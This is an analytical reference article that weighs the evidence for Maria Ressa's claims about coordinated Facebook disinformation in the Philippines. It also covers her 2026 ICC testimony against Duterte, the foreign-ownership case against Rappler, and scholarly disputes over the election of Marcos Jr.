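# Criticisms of Maria Ressa's account of disinformation, and her replies

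## What Ressa argues, from Rappler's 2016 series to her 2026 testimony

Maria Ressa is a Filipino-American journalist who argues that organised lying on social media, amplified by the platforms' design, has damaged democracy in the Philippines and elsewhere. She spent almost two decades on air with CNN, according to *What Happens When the Government Uses Facebook as a Weapon?* (2017), before co-founding Rappler, a news site in Manila. In 2021 she shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Her main adversary has been Rodrigo Duterte, a mayor of Davao City who was president from 2016 to 2022 and whose "war on drugs" killed thousands of people. During his presidency, regulators moved against Rappler over alleged foreign ownership, and a Manila court convicted Ressa of cyber libel, the Philippine crime of online defamation. Duterte, now 81, is on trial at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague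 over murders and attempted murders between 2011 and 2019. He denies all three charges, as Cole reported in *Nobel Peace Prize winner waves at Duterte as she testifies during ICC trial* (2026).

Ressa's argument contains four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Critics often treat them as one claim to accept or reject.

- **Coordinated networks attacked Duterte's critics.** A coordinated network is a set of accounts that work together to push a message or attack a target while appearing independent.
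- **Platform design favours lies and anger over facts.** Ressa told Hendrix (2021), in *Maria Ressa*, that Facebook's design "prioritizes the spread of lies laced with anger and hate over facts". Her reasoning goes back to 2016, when she wrote for Rappler that the ranking software rewards engagement, that emotional calls to action get a lot of it, and that the software cannot tell a true post from a false one.
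- **This changed political outcomes.** "2016 is the year Facebook broke democracy", she told Nieman Lab.
- **Platforms must therefore be regulated.** She wants the law to hold the companies to account for their design and their business models.

Someone can believe that the networks existed but doubt that they influenced an election, or accept the first three claims and still think regulation is a bad remedy. Most of Rappler's own evidence concerns the existence of the networks, which is also the best-supported claim.

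### The 26 accounts

In the autumn of 2016, an investment analyst named John Victorino sent Rappler a list of 26 Facebook accounts he found suspicious. In *How investigating a set of Facebook accounts revealed a coordinated effort*, Rappler researchers Tantuco and Bagayaua-Mendoza later explained what the newsroom did with the list.

The team put the details of each profile into spreadsheets and checked them. "Mutya Bautista" claimed to be a software analyst at the broadcaster ABS-CBN, which told Rappler she did not work there. Reverse image searches matched profile photos to Korean celebrities and, in one case, to a pornographic site. Every account had fewer than 50 friends and belonged to more groups than it had friends, which is odd in a country where people use Facebook to keep up with relatives abroad. Two accounts shared the same story on the same day with the same caption and punctuation.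 The accounts also kept promoting the same few websites, which were linked by a shared Google AdSense number (the code that identifies who collects a site's advertising money). An old domain record pointed to one man as the sites' possible operator.

This evidence shows that the people on the profiles were invented and makes it very likely that somebody ran the profiles as a group. Facebook eventually removed the accounts.

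The estimate of the accounts' reach is much weaker. In the first part of the October 2016 series, Rappler's *Propaganda war*, Ressa wrote that the 26 accounts extended to "a network that influences at least 3 million other accounts". Rappler probably got this number by adding up the membership of groups in which the accounts could post. Bautista, for example, had only 17 friends but had joined more than a hundred groups, which had over 2.3 million members between them. This method would count a person in five such groups five times, and most members of a big group never see any given post. The total would therefore be closer to an upper limit on the accounts' direct audience than to a minimum estimate of their influence. Rappler did not measure how many people read the posts or changed their minds because of them.

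Others also changed the figure when they repeated it. The Conversation's *Fighting back against prolific online harassment in the Philippines* gave it as "nearly three million" accounts. The Government of Canada's *From 'likes' to leaders*, a chapter that draws on Rappler's work, gave it as "up to three million Facebook users", although the original figure was a minimum and counted accounts rather than people.

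The 26 accounts were mainly a pro-Marcos network dating from the last quarter of 2015. They denied the abuses of martial law under Ferdinand Marcos and attacked the rivals of his son, who was then running for vice president. One of the websites they promoted also carried hoaxes in favour of Duterte, so the two camps overlapped. Still, the best-documented part of the series is evidence that coordinated networks existed in Philippine politics, and only indirect evidence that one of them targeted Duterte's critics.

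Ressa drew on other material for the attacks on critics. After a bombing in Davao in September 2016, pro-Duterte pages shared a Rappler story from March about a man caught with a bomb, as if it were new and justified Duterte's declaration of a "state of lawlessness". The story stayed in Rappler's top ten for more than 48 hours. A Rappler reporter who questioned Duterte about his wolf-whistling at another journalist received threats. Mocha Uson, a singer and dancer whose Facebook page had over 4 million followers, spread the word "presstitutes" for journalists at the large news groups. Ressa said a troll could earn up to 100,000 pesos a month, and a source told Rappler that a team of three operators could make as much as 5 million.

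At this point, Ressa wrote that it was not clear whether the accounts were working with official government channels. She also reported that Nic Gabunada, who ran Duterte's social media campaign, said he had spent 10 million pesos and recruited up to 500 volunteers, and that the posts came from real people, not bots.

Facebook's later findings make Gabunada's version less credible. In 2019 the company took down 67 pages, 68 accounts, 40 groups and 25 Instagram accounts because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake identities. Facebook's investigators traced the network to Gabunada, as Tordesillas reported in *Nic Gabunada's amazing social media network* (2019). This evidence comes from outside Rappler, from a company that can see account data no newsroom can. It makes it hard to dismiss coordinated pro-Duterte activity as a journalist's invention, though it does not prove that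 the volunteers of 2016 were fake.

Rappler's totals kept growing, and they are easy to misread. By November 2016 it had counted about 52,000 accounts that the propaganda network could "command and influence", including real supporters as well as fakes. Ressa then told a Senate hearing of 12.5 million accounts "being part of it". That figure is more plausibly the number of accounts Rappler was watching than the number of fakes it had found, since its database already held more than 11 million personal profiles in March 2017, including real ones. Inquirer's *Rappler links Duterte 2016 campaign to certain fake news* presented the figure as a discovery of millions of false accounts.

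### The attacks on Ressa herself

Ressa reported receiving as many as 90 hate messages an hour after the series appeared. The most detailed study of this abuse is *Maria Ressa* (2021), which Posetti, Maynard and Bontcheva wrote for the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) in Washington. They collected 399,131 tweets directed at her between December 2019 and February 2021, and about 56,400 Facebook posts and comments from 2016 to 2021. Language-processing software from the University of Sheffield then sorted the abuse by type.

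Almost 60% of the attacks targeted her professional credibility, with "liar" and "queen of fake news" among the most common insults. Over 40% were personal, and 14% of the abuse was misogynistic, sexist or sexually explicit. Of 9,433 comments on her professional Facebook page, 54% fell into clusters of attacks and 4% supported her, or about 14 hostile comments for each supportive one.

The percentages for types of abuse are shares of the abuse the team identified, so they do not measure how much of the whole sample was abusive. For the close analysis of Twitter, the team used 1,128 highly explicit tweets, well under 1% of those collected, but that share is not an abuse rate either. The software worked mostly on English and mixed English-Tagalog posts, and its developers estimate that it detects about half of the abusive messages in English. The study did not cover private messages on Facebook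 Messenger, where Ressa said she received the worst abuse.

A large volume of abuse can come from many angry people, so coordination needs separate evidence. Graphika, a firm that maps online networks, found some in 196,000 tweets from 9 to 17 June 2020, around the day of Ressa's cyber libel conviction. Messages of shock and support made up the largest group. But among almost 600 pro-Duterte accounts, more than 40 mentioned Ressa over 30 times each, and those accounts mostly retweeted messages from a select few. A little over a quarter of the pro-Duterte accounts had ten followers or fewer, and many were only months old. ICFJ presents this pattern as a "possible" sign of accounts created in bulk. In their summary, Posetti and colleagues go further, calling the coordination "a hallmark of State-led disinformation campaigns". Duterte denounced Ressa in public, and his government gave jobs to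 some of the bloggers who attacked her, but neither fact shows that officials ran the accounts in Graphika's data.

Rappler was also a partner in this research. It supplied Facebook data from its own database and helped analyse it, and the interviews were with Ressa, her colleagues and one of her lawyers. Rappler's involvement doesn't make the counts wrong, but the Twitter half of the study is more independent evidence because Sheffield and Graphika did the analysis.

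### The testimony in The Hague

Ressa was the first of about 100 witnesses the prosecution expects to call, according to CNA's *'The horror'* (2026). Her testimony in the first days of December 2026 is the fullest recent statement of her argument, and it goes further than the 2016 series.

*Ressa: Duterte gave police lethal license* (Apacible, 2026) reports that Ressa described a method with a fixed order. Operators start with a half-truth and seed it where it is likely to catch on. They then astroturf it, using coordinated accounts to fake grassroots support until the message seems widely accepted. "Key nodes", accounts with large followings, carry it to specific audiences. Ressa named three of them: Uson and the bloggers RJ Nieto and Sass Rogando Sasot. Years earlier, Rappler had matched each to a social class, Sasot to the top one per cent, Nieto to the middle class and Uson to the mass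 of voters.

One of her examples of loose facts was the number of drug users. Duterte spoke of four million in December 2016, while the government's own Dangerous Drugs Board estimated 1.8 million. Ressa testified that he had taken an older estimate of three million and added a million without data, and that officials then acted on the inflated figures.

Ressa had pointed out in the BBC's *Trolls and triumph* that Duterte's online campaign continued after he won the election, and she now told the court that it became more organised once he took office. *Duterte Trial* (Cuda, 2026) reports that, on her account, it was by then producing a programme of "manufactured consent". From this she drew her boldest conclusion, that the drug war could not have reached the scale it did without the systematic online operations. She argued that Duterte's threats, repeated all over social media, worked as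 "permission to kill", and that the harassment stopped journalists and civil society from fighting back with facts. She also said that online attacks had led to physical harm, citing the killing of 15 members of the human rights group Karapatan, which a government task force had attacked, as Umil reported in *Ressa's testimony proves a culture of impunity during Duterte presidency* (2026). The number of deaths alone cannot show that the online attacks caused them.

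Sasot disputed the testimony and denied any employment by, or financial ties to, the Duterte administration. The Canadian chapter is consistent with this only in that it lists government posts for Uson and Nieto and none for Sasot. The denial does not refute what Ressa said, because a blogger can be important in spreading a network's messages without drawing a salary from anyone. Proving coordination would require evidence such as shared instructions or messages, and independence is even harder to prove.

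Duterte's lead counsel, Peter Haynes, questioned what Ressa knew first-hand. *Ressa: no firsthand account of killings* (Apacible, 2026) reports that he asked her what hallmarks distinguished drug war killings from murders by rival gangs or vigilantes. Ressa acknowledged that she had not witnessed the killings or visited the scenes, and that she relied on sources and other journalists' reports. She answered that there had been a policy of impunity: "President Duterte said it repeatedly. He gave orders."

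That concession weakens her account of the killings more than her account of the online campaign, which she had experienced as a target and studied for years. The Philippine Truth Commission has better evidence on the killings, having documented at least 8,320 deaths from 2016 to 2022. It counted 151 killings in the 30 days before 1 July 2016, when Duterte promised to shield officers who killed drug suspects, and 671 in the next 30 days. Documented killings fell by 58% when the police withdrew from the campaign in early 2017, and killings attributed to the police rose more than fivefold after they returned on 6 March.

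These numbers largely answer Haynes, since gang feuds would be unlikely to follow the police timetable. But they also raise a problem for Ressa's claim about scale. In February 2017, while the police were out of the campaign, killings dropped even though the online attacks on Rappler were almost daily. Online operations were evidently not enough to sustain the drug war, but they could still have been necessary, as Ressa claims. Testing her claim would require a comparable drug war without the online campaign, and there isn't one.

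### The challenge to her expert status

The day after Ressa testified for the prosecution, the defence asked the judges to treat her only as a witness of fact and to limit her evidence to what she had personally observed. 菲律宾商报's *杜特地辯護團隊要求ICC 拒絕讓雷薩擔任專家證人* (2026), a report in a Chinese-language newspaper in Manila, describes the filing. Haynes, for the defence, argued that Ressa's degree in English literature, certificate in theatre and dance, journalism and Nobel Prize did not qualify her to analyse online targeting. He also argued that she was not neutral, because she regards herself as Duterte's victim and has called him a dictator and a misogynist. He complained that the prosecution had not identified which parts of her statement were expert opinion.

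The point about degrees is the least persuasive of these. Ressa has worked on this material for a decade, and by January 2021 Rappler's database held over 471 million public Facebook posts, though her research team did much of the technical work. She is not neutral, which gives the judges a reason to look for corroboration. The defence accepted that Ressa sees herself as a target of online attacks. Its best point is that being attacked does not equip a person to say who organised the attacks or what effect they had on others. Ressa's own caution about the state's role in 2016 shows how hard it is to identify the organisers.

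The case is before Trial Chamber III. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on Request to Withdraw as Counsel for Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) lists its judges as Joanna Korner, Keebong Paek and Nicolas Guillou. Philstar.com reported on 8 December, in *ICC rejected Duterte lawyers' bid to limit Ressa's testimony* (2026), that the judges rejected the challenge and upheld Ressa's status as an expert witness. She may therefore give opinions as well as recount events. The judges can still give those opinions a lot of weight or very little, and the ruling does not endorse her view that the drug war needed social media to reach its scale. They may never have to decide whether it did, because the charges concern Duterte's responsibility for particular murders and attempted murders, and a court can settle those without knowing how many people would have died without Facebook.

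## The foreign ownership case against Rappler, 2015 to 2026

The dispute over Rappler's ownership goes back to 2015, a year before the propaganda series, when the company raised money from two foreign investors. The Philippine Constitution reserves the ownership and management of mass media for Filipino citizens, or for companies that Filipinos wholly own and manage, so even a small foreign shareholding breaks the rule. The Philippine Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered Rappler's closure in *In Re* (2018), where it said the rule was meant to prevent foreigners "from wielding influence over the minds of the Filipino people".

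Media companies that want foreign money have therefore sold Philippine Depositary Receipts (PDRs), which give holders the economic benefit of a company's shares without ownership of them or a vote. Rappler Inc. runs the news site, and its parent company, Rappler Holdings, which dates from December 2014, held almost 99% of Rappler Inc.'s shares. Rappler Holdings kept and voted those shares, and sold PDRs tied to some of them. If Rappler Inc. paid a dividend, Rappler Holdings would pass the cash on to the PDR holders. By 2018 it had passed on nothing, because Rappler Inc. had no retained earnings to pay out.

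North Base Media, an investment firm focused on journalism, bought about 12 million PDRs in mid-2015 through a partnership in the Cayman Islands. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, bought about 7.2 million that October. Rappler announced both deals at the time.

Rappler wanted money to expand abroad but was wary of taking more from the Filipino businessmen who already held shares. It told the SEC that a larger stake might let them override the journalists, who had a say over both commercial and editorial decisions. Selling PDRs let it raise money without giving the investors votes. The foreign ownership case arose from a promise that Rappler Holdings made to Omidyar as part of the sale.

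### The veto clause

The Solicitor General, the government's lawyer, asked the SEC on 14 December 2016 to investigate the PDRs. The SEC ultimately objected only to clause 12.2.2 of the Omidyar contract. It found nothing wrong with North Base's PDRs and did not dispute that PDRs are legal in general.

Under that clause, Rappler Holdings agreed to stop Rappler Inc. from changing its articles of incorporation or by-laws, or taking any other action, in a way that would prejudice the rights attached to Omidyar's PDRs. Rappler could take such a step only after discussing it with Omidyar in good faith and getting approval from investors holding two-thirds of all the PDRs. Omidyar held about 37.5% of the PDRs and North Base held the other 62.5%, which was less than two-thirds, so Omidyar could block the step by refusing its consent.

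The government's best argument is that a veto gives an outsider some control over a company. Suppose all the shareholders want to rewrite the by-laws, and someone who owns no shares can stop them. That person cannot choose the company's policy, but can keep the company as it is and can ask for something in return for agreeing to a change. The SEC called this "negative control".

In *Rappler SEC Case Review Decision* (2018), the Court of Appeals ruling on Rappler's first challenge, Justice Santos made the argument more carefully than the SEC had. Philippine law leaves amendments of a company's articles to its directors and shareholders. Santos reasoned that by giving Omidyar a say, Rappler Holdings had in effect shared its vote with a foreigner. He cited securities rules under which one company can control another through an agreement, without a majority of the votes. He also quoted a Supreme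 Court justice who had listed financial derivatives with conditions attached among the ways to gain control without voting shares.

Rappler compared the clause to the promises that lenders routinely require of borrowers. Santos replied that a lender's purpose is to get repaid, whereas this clause let Omidyar take part in Rappler's decisions. The difference is smaller than he suggested, because by Rappler's account the clause also protected money already invested. Omidyar had bought in after North Base and bought less, and Rappler said the clause was there to stop Rappler Holdings from later giving North Base or a new investor a better deal at Omidyar's expense.

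The SEC's reasoning had a larger gap. Its rules define control as the power to *determine* a company's financial and operating policies, but in its decision the SEC stretched this to "any influence over corporate policy". A limited veto gives an investor some influence, but it is much less clearly a power to determine policy. The constitutional text mentions ownership and management, but not influence. The SEC also argued that an investor who did not expect much profit must have wanted control. That does not follow, because a philanthropic investor may simply have wanted the news site to exist.

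Duterte claimed publicly that Americans owned Rappler, a much cruder accusation than the SEC's. The claim was part of what the International Press Institute (IPI), a press-freedom group, describes as a continuous assault on news companies that he accused of tax evasion and foreign ownership. It contradicts the SEC's findings that all the shareholders, directors and officers of both Rappler companies were Filipino, and that Omidyar had not become a shareholder of either.

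### Rappler's answers

Rappler gave several answers, the weakest of which was that it was a technology company and not a mass media business. The SEC pointed to Rappler's corporate papers, which listed news among its purposes, and to a Supreme Court case in which Rappler had demanded the same access to presidential debates as other mass media. The SEC also reasoned that the ownership rule covers newer technologies, and named social media as an example. Read literally, that reasoning would seem to cover Facebook, an American company with a far bigger Philippine audience than Rappler's.

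Rappler had a stronger case in saying that PDRs are not ownership. Inquirer's *Rappler wins appeal vs SEC shutdown order* (2024) reports that it also called Omidyar a silent investor. Omidyar's conduct fits that description. Rappler never tried to amend its articles after the sale, so Omidyar had no amendment to veto, and in December 2017 Omidyar signed a waiver of its rights under the clause. But Omidyar was silent by choice, since the clause had given it a veto. It also signed the waiver more than four months into the SEC's formal investigation, and under the waiver's terms, signing it was not an admission that the clause was unlawful.

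Other companies had also sold PDRs, including the broadcasters ABS-CBN and GMA and the telecoms company Globe. After its first acquittal in the tax cases, Rappler complained that the tax bureau had singled it out for a method other media companies had used. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that PDRs are a disguised form of ownership, but it answers the SEC's narrower objection only if the other companies' contracts contained similar vetoes. Rappler addressed that objection more directly when it told the Court of Appeals that the SEC had approved PDRs with similar terms.

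Rappler also said in 2018 that it had submitted the disputed contract to the SEC in 2015 and that the SEC had accepted it, according to VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking group. According to the SEC's decision, however, the 2015 filings were notices from Rappler Holdings claiming that the sales were exempt from registration, the notices did not have to include the contract, and Rappler supplied a copy in February 2017. If so, the SEC had known about the sale since 2015 but had not approved the clause.

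Finally, Rappler said the case was retaliation for its reporting. The timing supports this, because the Solicitor General's request came about two months after the propaganda series began. The day after the SEC announced the closure order, Duterte called Rappler a "fake news outlet", and the following month he banned its reporters from the presidential palace. Rappler stayed open, but the case hurt the company. In a statement quoted in *Court of Appeals restores Rappler's media license* (2024), Rappler said that banks had refused its business, advertisers had shied away and it had been forced to close its Jakarta bureau.

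However, a government can have a bad motive for enforcing a real rule. Evidence of retaliation helps explain why the SEC picked this contract and demanded the heaviest penalty, but it does not help a court interpret clause 12.2.2.

### From the closure order to the Supreme Court

On 11 January 2018, the SEC declared the Omidyar PDRs void as a fraudulent transaction and revoked the incorporation certificates of both Rappler companies. The commission had received its investigators' report only the day before and adopted it in full. The order did not take immediate effect, and Rappler kept publishing while it appealed.

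In February 2018, Omidyar donated its PDRs, worth about $1.5 million, to Rappler's Filipino staff, according to Marzan in *Supreme Court closes SEC case against Rappler*.

The Court of Appeals denied Rappler's petition on 26 July 2018. Santos wrote that under a "zero" standard the clause appeared "tantamount to some foreign control". He also rejected the complaint that the SEC had denied Rappler a fair process. The SEC had not followed its own procedure exactly, but Rappler had known the accusation and had a chance to answer it.

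The court was more favourable to Rappler on the penalty, though. Santos noted that the SEC had previously treated revocation as a last resort and had once given companies a year to fix breaches of nationality rules. The donation appeared to have removed the foreign control permanently, but Rappler had not shown the court the donation document. The judges therefore sent the case back to the SEC and ordered it to examine the donation's terms and decide whether it mitigated or cured the violation. They upheld that ruling in February 2019, as Inquirer's *CA rejects anew Rappler bid on foreign investor* reported.

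The SEC did not respond until 28 June 2022, two days before Duterte left office, when it reaffirmed the revocation. It dismissed the 2017 waiver as "merely an afterthought", according to the Philippine News Agency's *SEC upholds shutdown order vs. Rappler*, and ruled that the donation had not cured the violation. The SEC reached this position without holding a hearing or looking at the donation, though the position was defensible in principle, since correcting a violation later does not mean it never happened.

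In the next appeal, a different division of the Court of Appeals ordered the SEC on 23 July 2024 to restore Rappler's certificates. The judges found that the SEC had ignored the 2018 order and avoided giving Rappler a chance to present the donation papers, and said that this alone was reason enough to reverse the SEC's decision. They also wrote that the SEC had charged at Rappler "like a bull seeing red".

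#### What the 2024 decision held

Reports differ on whether the court found that the PDRs had never given Omidyar control or that his exit had cured a real defect. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, took the first view. Its *Philippine court overturns Rappler shutdown order* (2024) reported that the ruling "validated Rappler's defense that the PDRs did not confer ownership or control". The Inquirer's account sounds much more like the second view. It quoted the court as saying that Omidyar's "waiver", by which the newspaper meant the donation, had "eliminated any and all constitutional violations committed" by Rappler.

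The court used both lines of reasoning, which concern different questions. On ownership, it fully sided with Rappler. It said nothing in the law stops Filipinos from making PDR agreements, even over shares that only Filipinos may own, as long as the Filipino shareholder keeps the right to vote the shares, sell them and receive dividends. Rappler Holdings had kept all of these rights, so it had "full beneficial ownership", in the words quoted by GMA News' *CA orders SEC to restore Rappler certificate of incorporation*.

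The court was more cautious about control. It found that Filipinos "currently" owned and managed Rappler entirely. It also rejected the SEC's view that a violation could justify closing a news company even after the company had remedied it, calling that view "draconian". The judges would have had little need to discuss a remedied violation if they had found that the clause never gave Omidyar any control. They may have meant that even if there had been a violation, it was over, but that is still a weaker finding than the one in CPJ's summary. The decision is best read as holding that Omidyar never owned any part of Rappler and that whatever control the clause gave it had ended.

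The SEC asked the court to reconsider, and on 11 July 2025 it refused. This time the judges came closer to clearing Rappler's past conduct, writing that Omidyar and Rappler had "consistently shown good faith", even before the revocation, according to Daily Tribune's *Rappler wins in CA ruling; shutdown order blocked* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the SEC's finding of fraud. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Philippine Supreme Court closes case*, a statement from the London barristers who represent Ressa, adds that the court accused the SEC of "bias" and of finding foreign influence "[w]ithout evidence". The criticism about evidence is too strong if it covers the 2018 decision, since the SEC then had the text of the clause, which Santos had thought enough for "some foreign control".

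The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. The Solicitor General asked it for more time to file a petition against the 2024 ruling, but withdrew the request before filing one. The court granted the withdrawal on 20 January 2026 and declared the case "closed and terminated", in a resolution made public on 2 April, according to PhilSTAR Life's *SC closes 2018 SEC shutdown case vs Rappler* (2026).

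Rappler's victory is final, but the Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of the case, including whether a veto in a PDR can amount to foreign control. If another media company had a similar clause, the Court of Appeals' 2018 reasoning would count against it and the 2024 reasoning would support it.

### The criminal cases

The PDRs also led to criminal charges. The tax bureau argued that Rappler Holdings had acted as a dealer in securities, buying shares in Rappler Inc. and making a taxable profit by selling PDRs to foreigners. *Court of Tax Appeals rules in favour of holding party*, by the law firm SyCipLaw, explains that this argument failed because buying shares in its own subsidiary and raising money against them did not make Rappler Holdings a dealer, and it had earned no trading income from the sale.

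The Court of Tax Appeals acquitted Ressa and Rappler Holdings of four charges in January 2023 by a vote of 3-0. The full court upheld that outcome in February 2025, finding that Rappler had issued the PDRs for a legitimate business purpose, according to GMA News' *Tax appeals court upholds acquittal of Ressa, Rappler*. A trial court in Pasig, a city in Metro Manila, acquitted them of a fifth charge, over Rappler Holdings' 2015 tax return, according to SunStar's *Pasig court acquits Maria Ressa, Rappler in tax evasion case*. The tax court affirmed that acquittal in July 2024, GMA News reported. These rulings weaken the claim that the PDR sale was a sham, but the courts did not need to decide whether Omidyar's veto was constitutional.

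The charge closest to the SEC's case came under the Anti-Dummy Law, which punishes Filipinos who lend their names or citizenship to help foreigners get around nationality rules. Ressa, executive editor Glenda Gloria and four former directors stood trial in Pasig. On 13 June 2025 the judge dismissed the case after the prosecution had presented its evidence, without requiring a defence. She called the evidence "grossly insufficient", according to Inquirer's *Pasig court junks antidummy case vs Rappler execs*. The government had failed to prove its most serious accusation, that Ressa and her colleagues had fronted for a foreigner. The acquittal doesn't prove the SEC wrong about the clause, because the prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the SEC had needed only evidence that a reasonable person might accept.

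Sources disagree about which cases against Ressa remain open. IPI counted 22 of the 23 as finished by June 2025, leaving only the cyber libel conviction, which is under appeal. The courts that tried the charges over the PDRs acquitted her on all of them, but in 2026 her lawyers at Doughty Street Chambers said she still faced criminal tax proceedings linked to the ownership allegation. They may mean a government appeal, since in 2024 they said the authorities were appealing her acquittals in the tax cases.

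### If the funding charge were true

If the SEC was right that Omidyar had some control over Rappler from October 2015, Rappler broke a constitutional rule. Omidyar would also have had that control while it investigated the 26 fake Facebook accounts and published its propaganda series, so readers would have a reason to ask whether the investor influenced Rappler's choice of subjects.

The suspicion would matter most where readers have to trust Rappler, for example on its running totals of accounts in the propaganda network or its anonymous source on what trolls earned. It would matter very little for the fake profiles themselves, since ABS-CBN had never employed "Mutya Bautista", regardless of who held Rappler's PDRs. Omidyar's contract also has no bearing on the pro-Duterte network that Facebook itself traced to Duterte's social media manager.

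Clause 12.2.2 was also poorly suited to influencing coverage. It let Omidyar protect its PDRs against changes to the company, but not choose an editor or approve a story. An investor who wanted particular coverage would have more leverage by offering the prospect of a second investment, and a Filipino shareholder or a big advertiser can apply the same pressure without breaking any ownership rule.

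The PDRs also do not support the separate allegation that the US government funds Rappler. Omidyar Network is a private firm, and the SEC's decision does not mention US government money. A government grant would raise the same question about trust, but the ownership rule might not cover it, because a grant need not give the donor shares or a veto.

Secret foreign influence would do more damage to Ressa's standing, because she asks the public to care about who is behind the messages they see. Rappler's record on disclosure is fairly good. It named both investors publicly in 2015, though Rappler and the SEC disagree about whether the SEC received the contract with the veto clause that year or only in February 2017.

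## Whether disinformation has the political effects Ressa describes

Some of the best-informed objections to Ressa's account come from Philippine scholars who agree with her that paid troll networks exist but disagree about what drives the networks and how easily they can change a voter's mind.

### The advertisers behind the trolls

Jonathan Corpus Ong, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Jason Cabañes, now at De La Salle University in Manila, spent a year from December 2016 interviewing people who produced disinformation. *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018) draws on their interviews with six strategists, five anonymous influencers and nine operators of fake accounts. Some interviewees handed over their passwords, so the researchers could check their claims against their posts.

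A campaign began when a politician hired a strategist, usually someone with a day job at a small advertising or public relations agency. The strategist wrote the plan, managed the budget and hired influencers, whose pages had between 50,000 and 2 million followers and normally posted jokes, inspirational quotes or celebrity news. The influencers pushed the client's hashtags and memes without telling followers they were paid to. Operators of fake accounts then shared the posts to create "illusions of engagement", hoping real supporters would take over.

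These interviews with people inside the disinformation trade support Ressa's claim about coordinated networks. But Ong and Cabañes trace the trade to the advertising industry and political patronage. In the Philippines, powerful families keep followers through favours and obligations, parties stand for little, and candidates compete on personal image, so politicians need image-makers. If that is right, the strategists would still have their skills and clients even if Facebook deleted every fake account. Ong and Cabañes name Ressa as the leading advocate of lobbying Facebook to act, and argue that blacklists and takedowns do not address the underlying business.

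Ong and Cabañes have better evidence on how the disinformation trade works than on where it comes from. They started with personal contacts in advertising and asked them for introductions, so they were likely to find advertisers in charge. The influencers' pay also points to the platforms' role, because strategists often paid by reach and engagement, and Ressa says the ranking software rewards engagement. Rappler published an article by Ong and Cabañes about their research, so it evidently did not regard the work as hostile.

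Ong has since extended the argument to other countries. For *What counter-disinformation funders got wrong* (2026), he and Dean Jackson of the University of Pittsburgh drew on workshops and interviews with over 100 civil society leaders, researchers and technology policy experts. Angelo (2026) explains in *Funders keep missing disinformation's real battleground* that the participants saw disinformation mainly as an economic and social problem, tied to inequality and insecure work. A Philippine participant complained that funders were "obsessed with tools that are scalable" and had little interest in community dialogues. These accounts are good evidence of what practitioners want funded, but they do not measure what causes disinformation. Ressa also blames an economic system, but she mostly means the platforms' trade in personal data.

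### What audiences do with it

In *Consuming Digital Disinformation*, Cabañes and Santiago (2023) studied the people who see the posts. Before the 2022 election, they interviewed members of Manila's "precarious middle class", who can afford a coffee at Starbucks but not a house in a gated community.

Some anti-Chinese posts supported Duterte and others opposed him. They did not shift the interviewees' support for him or opposition to him, but they did seem to reinforce prejudice. One man who considered himself fair-minded claimed that 90% of Chinese migrants were in the country illegally.

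Posts presenting Ferdinand Marcos's martial law as a golden age had more effect, because they appealed to an existing wish for a strong leader. Luz, a 40-year-old financial adviser, believed in the golden age even though her grandparents had told her about the curfews. They had also told her that life was very good under martial law, so her belief had a source older than Facebook. Cabañes and Santiago argue that Duterte's presidency strengthened this wish, which made some people receptive to the posts and then to Marcos's son as a candidate.

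They criticise "techno-determinism", the view that platforms have great power to manipulate users, who can do little to resist. *Chasing the Wind* (2026), a Philippine study of influence operations in the 2025 midterm elections, finds the same tendency in disinformation research and attributes it partly to methods that count each false post as a separate object.

Interviews are good at showing how someone reasons but poor at detecting small effects. People often don't notice what has influenced them, and a study like this one could easily miss a campaign that swayed 2% of voters.

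### The election of Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the dictator's son, won the presidency in May 2022 with 31.6 million votes to Leni Robredo's 15.0 million, according to *Philippine Elections 2022* (McCargo, 2022). Disinformation alone could account for that result only if it won over about 8.3 million of his voters, more than a quarter, who would otherwise have voted for Robredo.

Ressa made a more limited claim a month before the vote, when she told an event held by *The Atlantic* that if Marcos won, it would be "partly" because of disinformation, Rappler reported. But in the same answer she said that when you "pound" disinformation, "you can change history in front of your eyes", and that this had happened to the Philippines. In her Nobel lecture, which Inquirer's *Beyond the disinformation narrative* quotes, she spoke of "cheap armies on social media tearing down democracy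 in at least 81 countries". The number matches the Oxford Internet Institute's 2020 count of countries with organised social media manipulation. That count records attempts and does not show that democracy suffered in all 81.

The "partly" claim is easy to defend but hard to test, because it would be true even if disinformation had shifted only 1% of the vote. The claim that Facebook "broke democracy" needs far more evidence.

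Dulay, Hicken and colleagues (2023), in *Continuity, history, and identity*, used a nationally representative survey and found that support for Duterte, a favourable view of the elder Marcos and martial law, and ethnic identity, measured by language, strongly predicted support for Marcos. Age, education and income were not strong predictors. Similarly, a Pulse Asia poll of 2,400 people in April 2022 put Marcos at 56% or 57% in every socio-economic class, according to Manila Bulletin's *BBM-Sara still leading in Pulse Asia's survey* (2022). These results make it hard to explain his victory by saying that poor or uneducated voters were unusually easy to fool.

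The survey is weaker evidence against Ressa's account than it first appears, because disinformation could have worked through one of the main predictors, a favourable view of martial law. The pro-Marcos networks were trying to produce that view, and the survey cannot show where people got it. The Inquirer column suggests that the causation may also run the other way, with some people believing in the golden age because they already liked the Marcoses.

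*Coattailing for Regime Continuity* (Mendoza, Deinla and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for Ressa's view. In its survey of 1,500 Filipinos, trust in social media and support for Duterte and his policies both correlated with voting for Marcos. However, the sample was not random, and Marcos supporters may have trusted social media because they had already given up on newspapers and television.

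McCargo notes that polls had Marcos well ahead by early December 2021 and that little changed before the vote, so false posts in the last few months are unlikely to have decided the election. The longer effort to restore his family's name, including the network Rappler traced to 2015, might have helped build his lead. Marcos also had an alliance with Duterte's daughter Sara, who ran for vice president and won even more votes than he did.

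In his essay on the election, published in the same collection, Ong accepts that social media was "central" to Marcos's success but rejects the idea of "technological brainwashing". He cites an appearance Ressa made the day after the vote as an example of the assumption that voters are brainwashed. On his account, the Marcos family's rebranding began before social media, with lifestyle magazines and fashion endorsements. Social media then let fans take part, for example by cutting official videos into TikTok clips. Marcos's sister Imee mocked Robredo in YouTube skits as the bumbling "Len-Len". Fact-checking did little against such satire, or against the larger story that liberal elites had persecuted the Marcoses.

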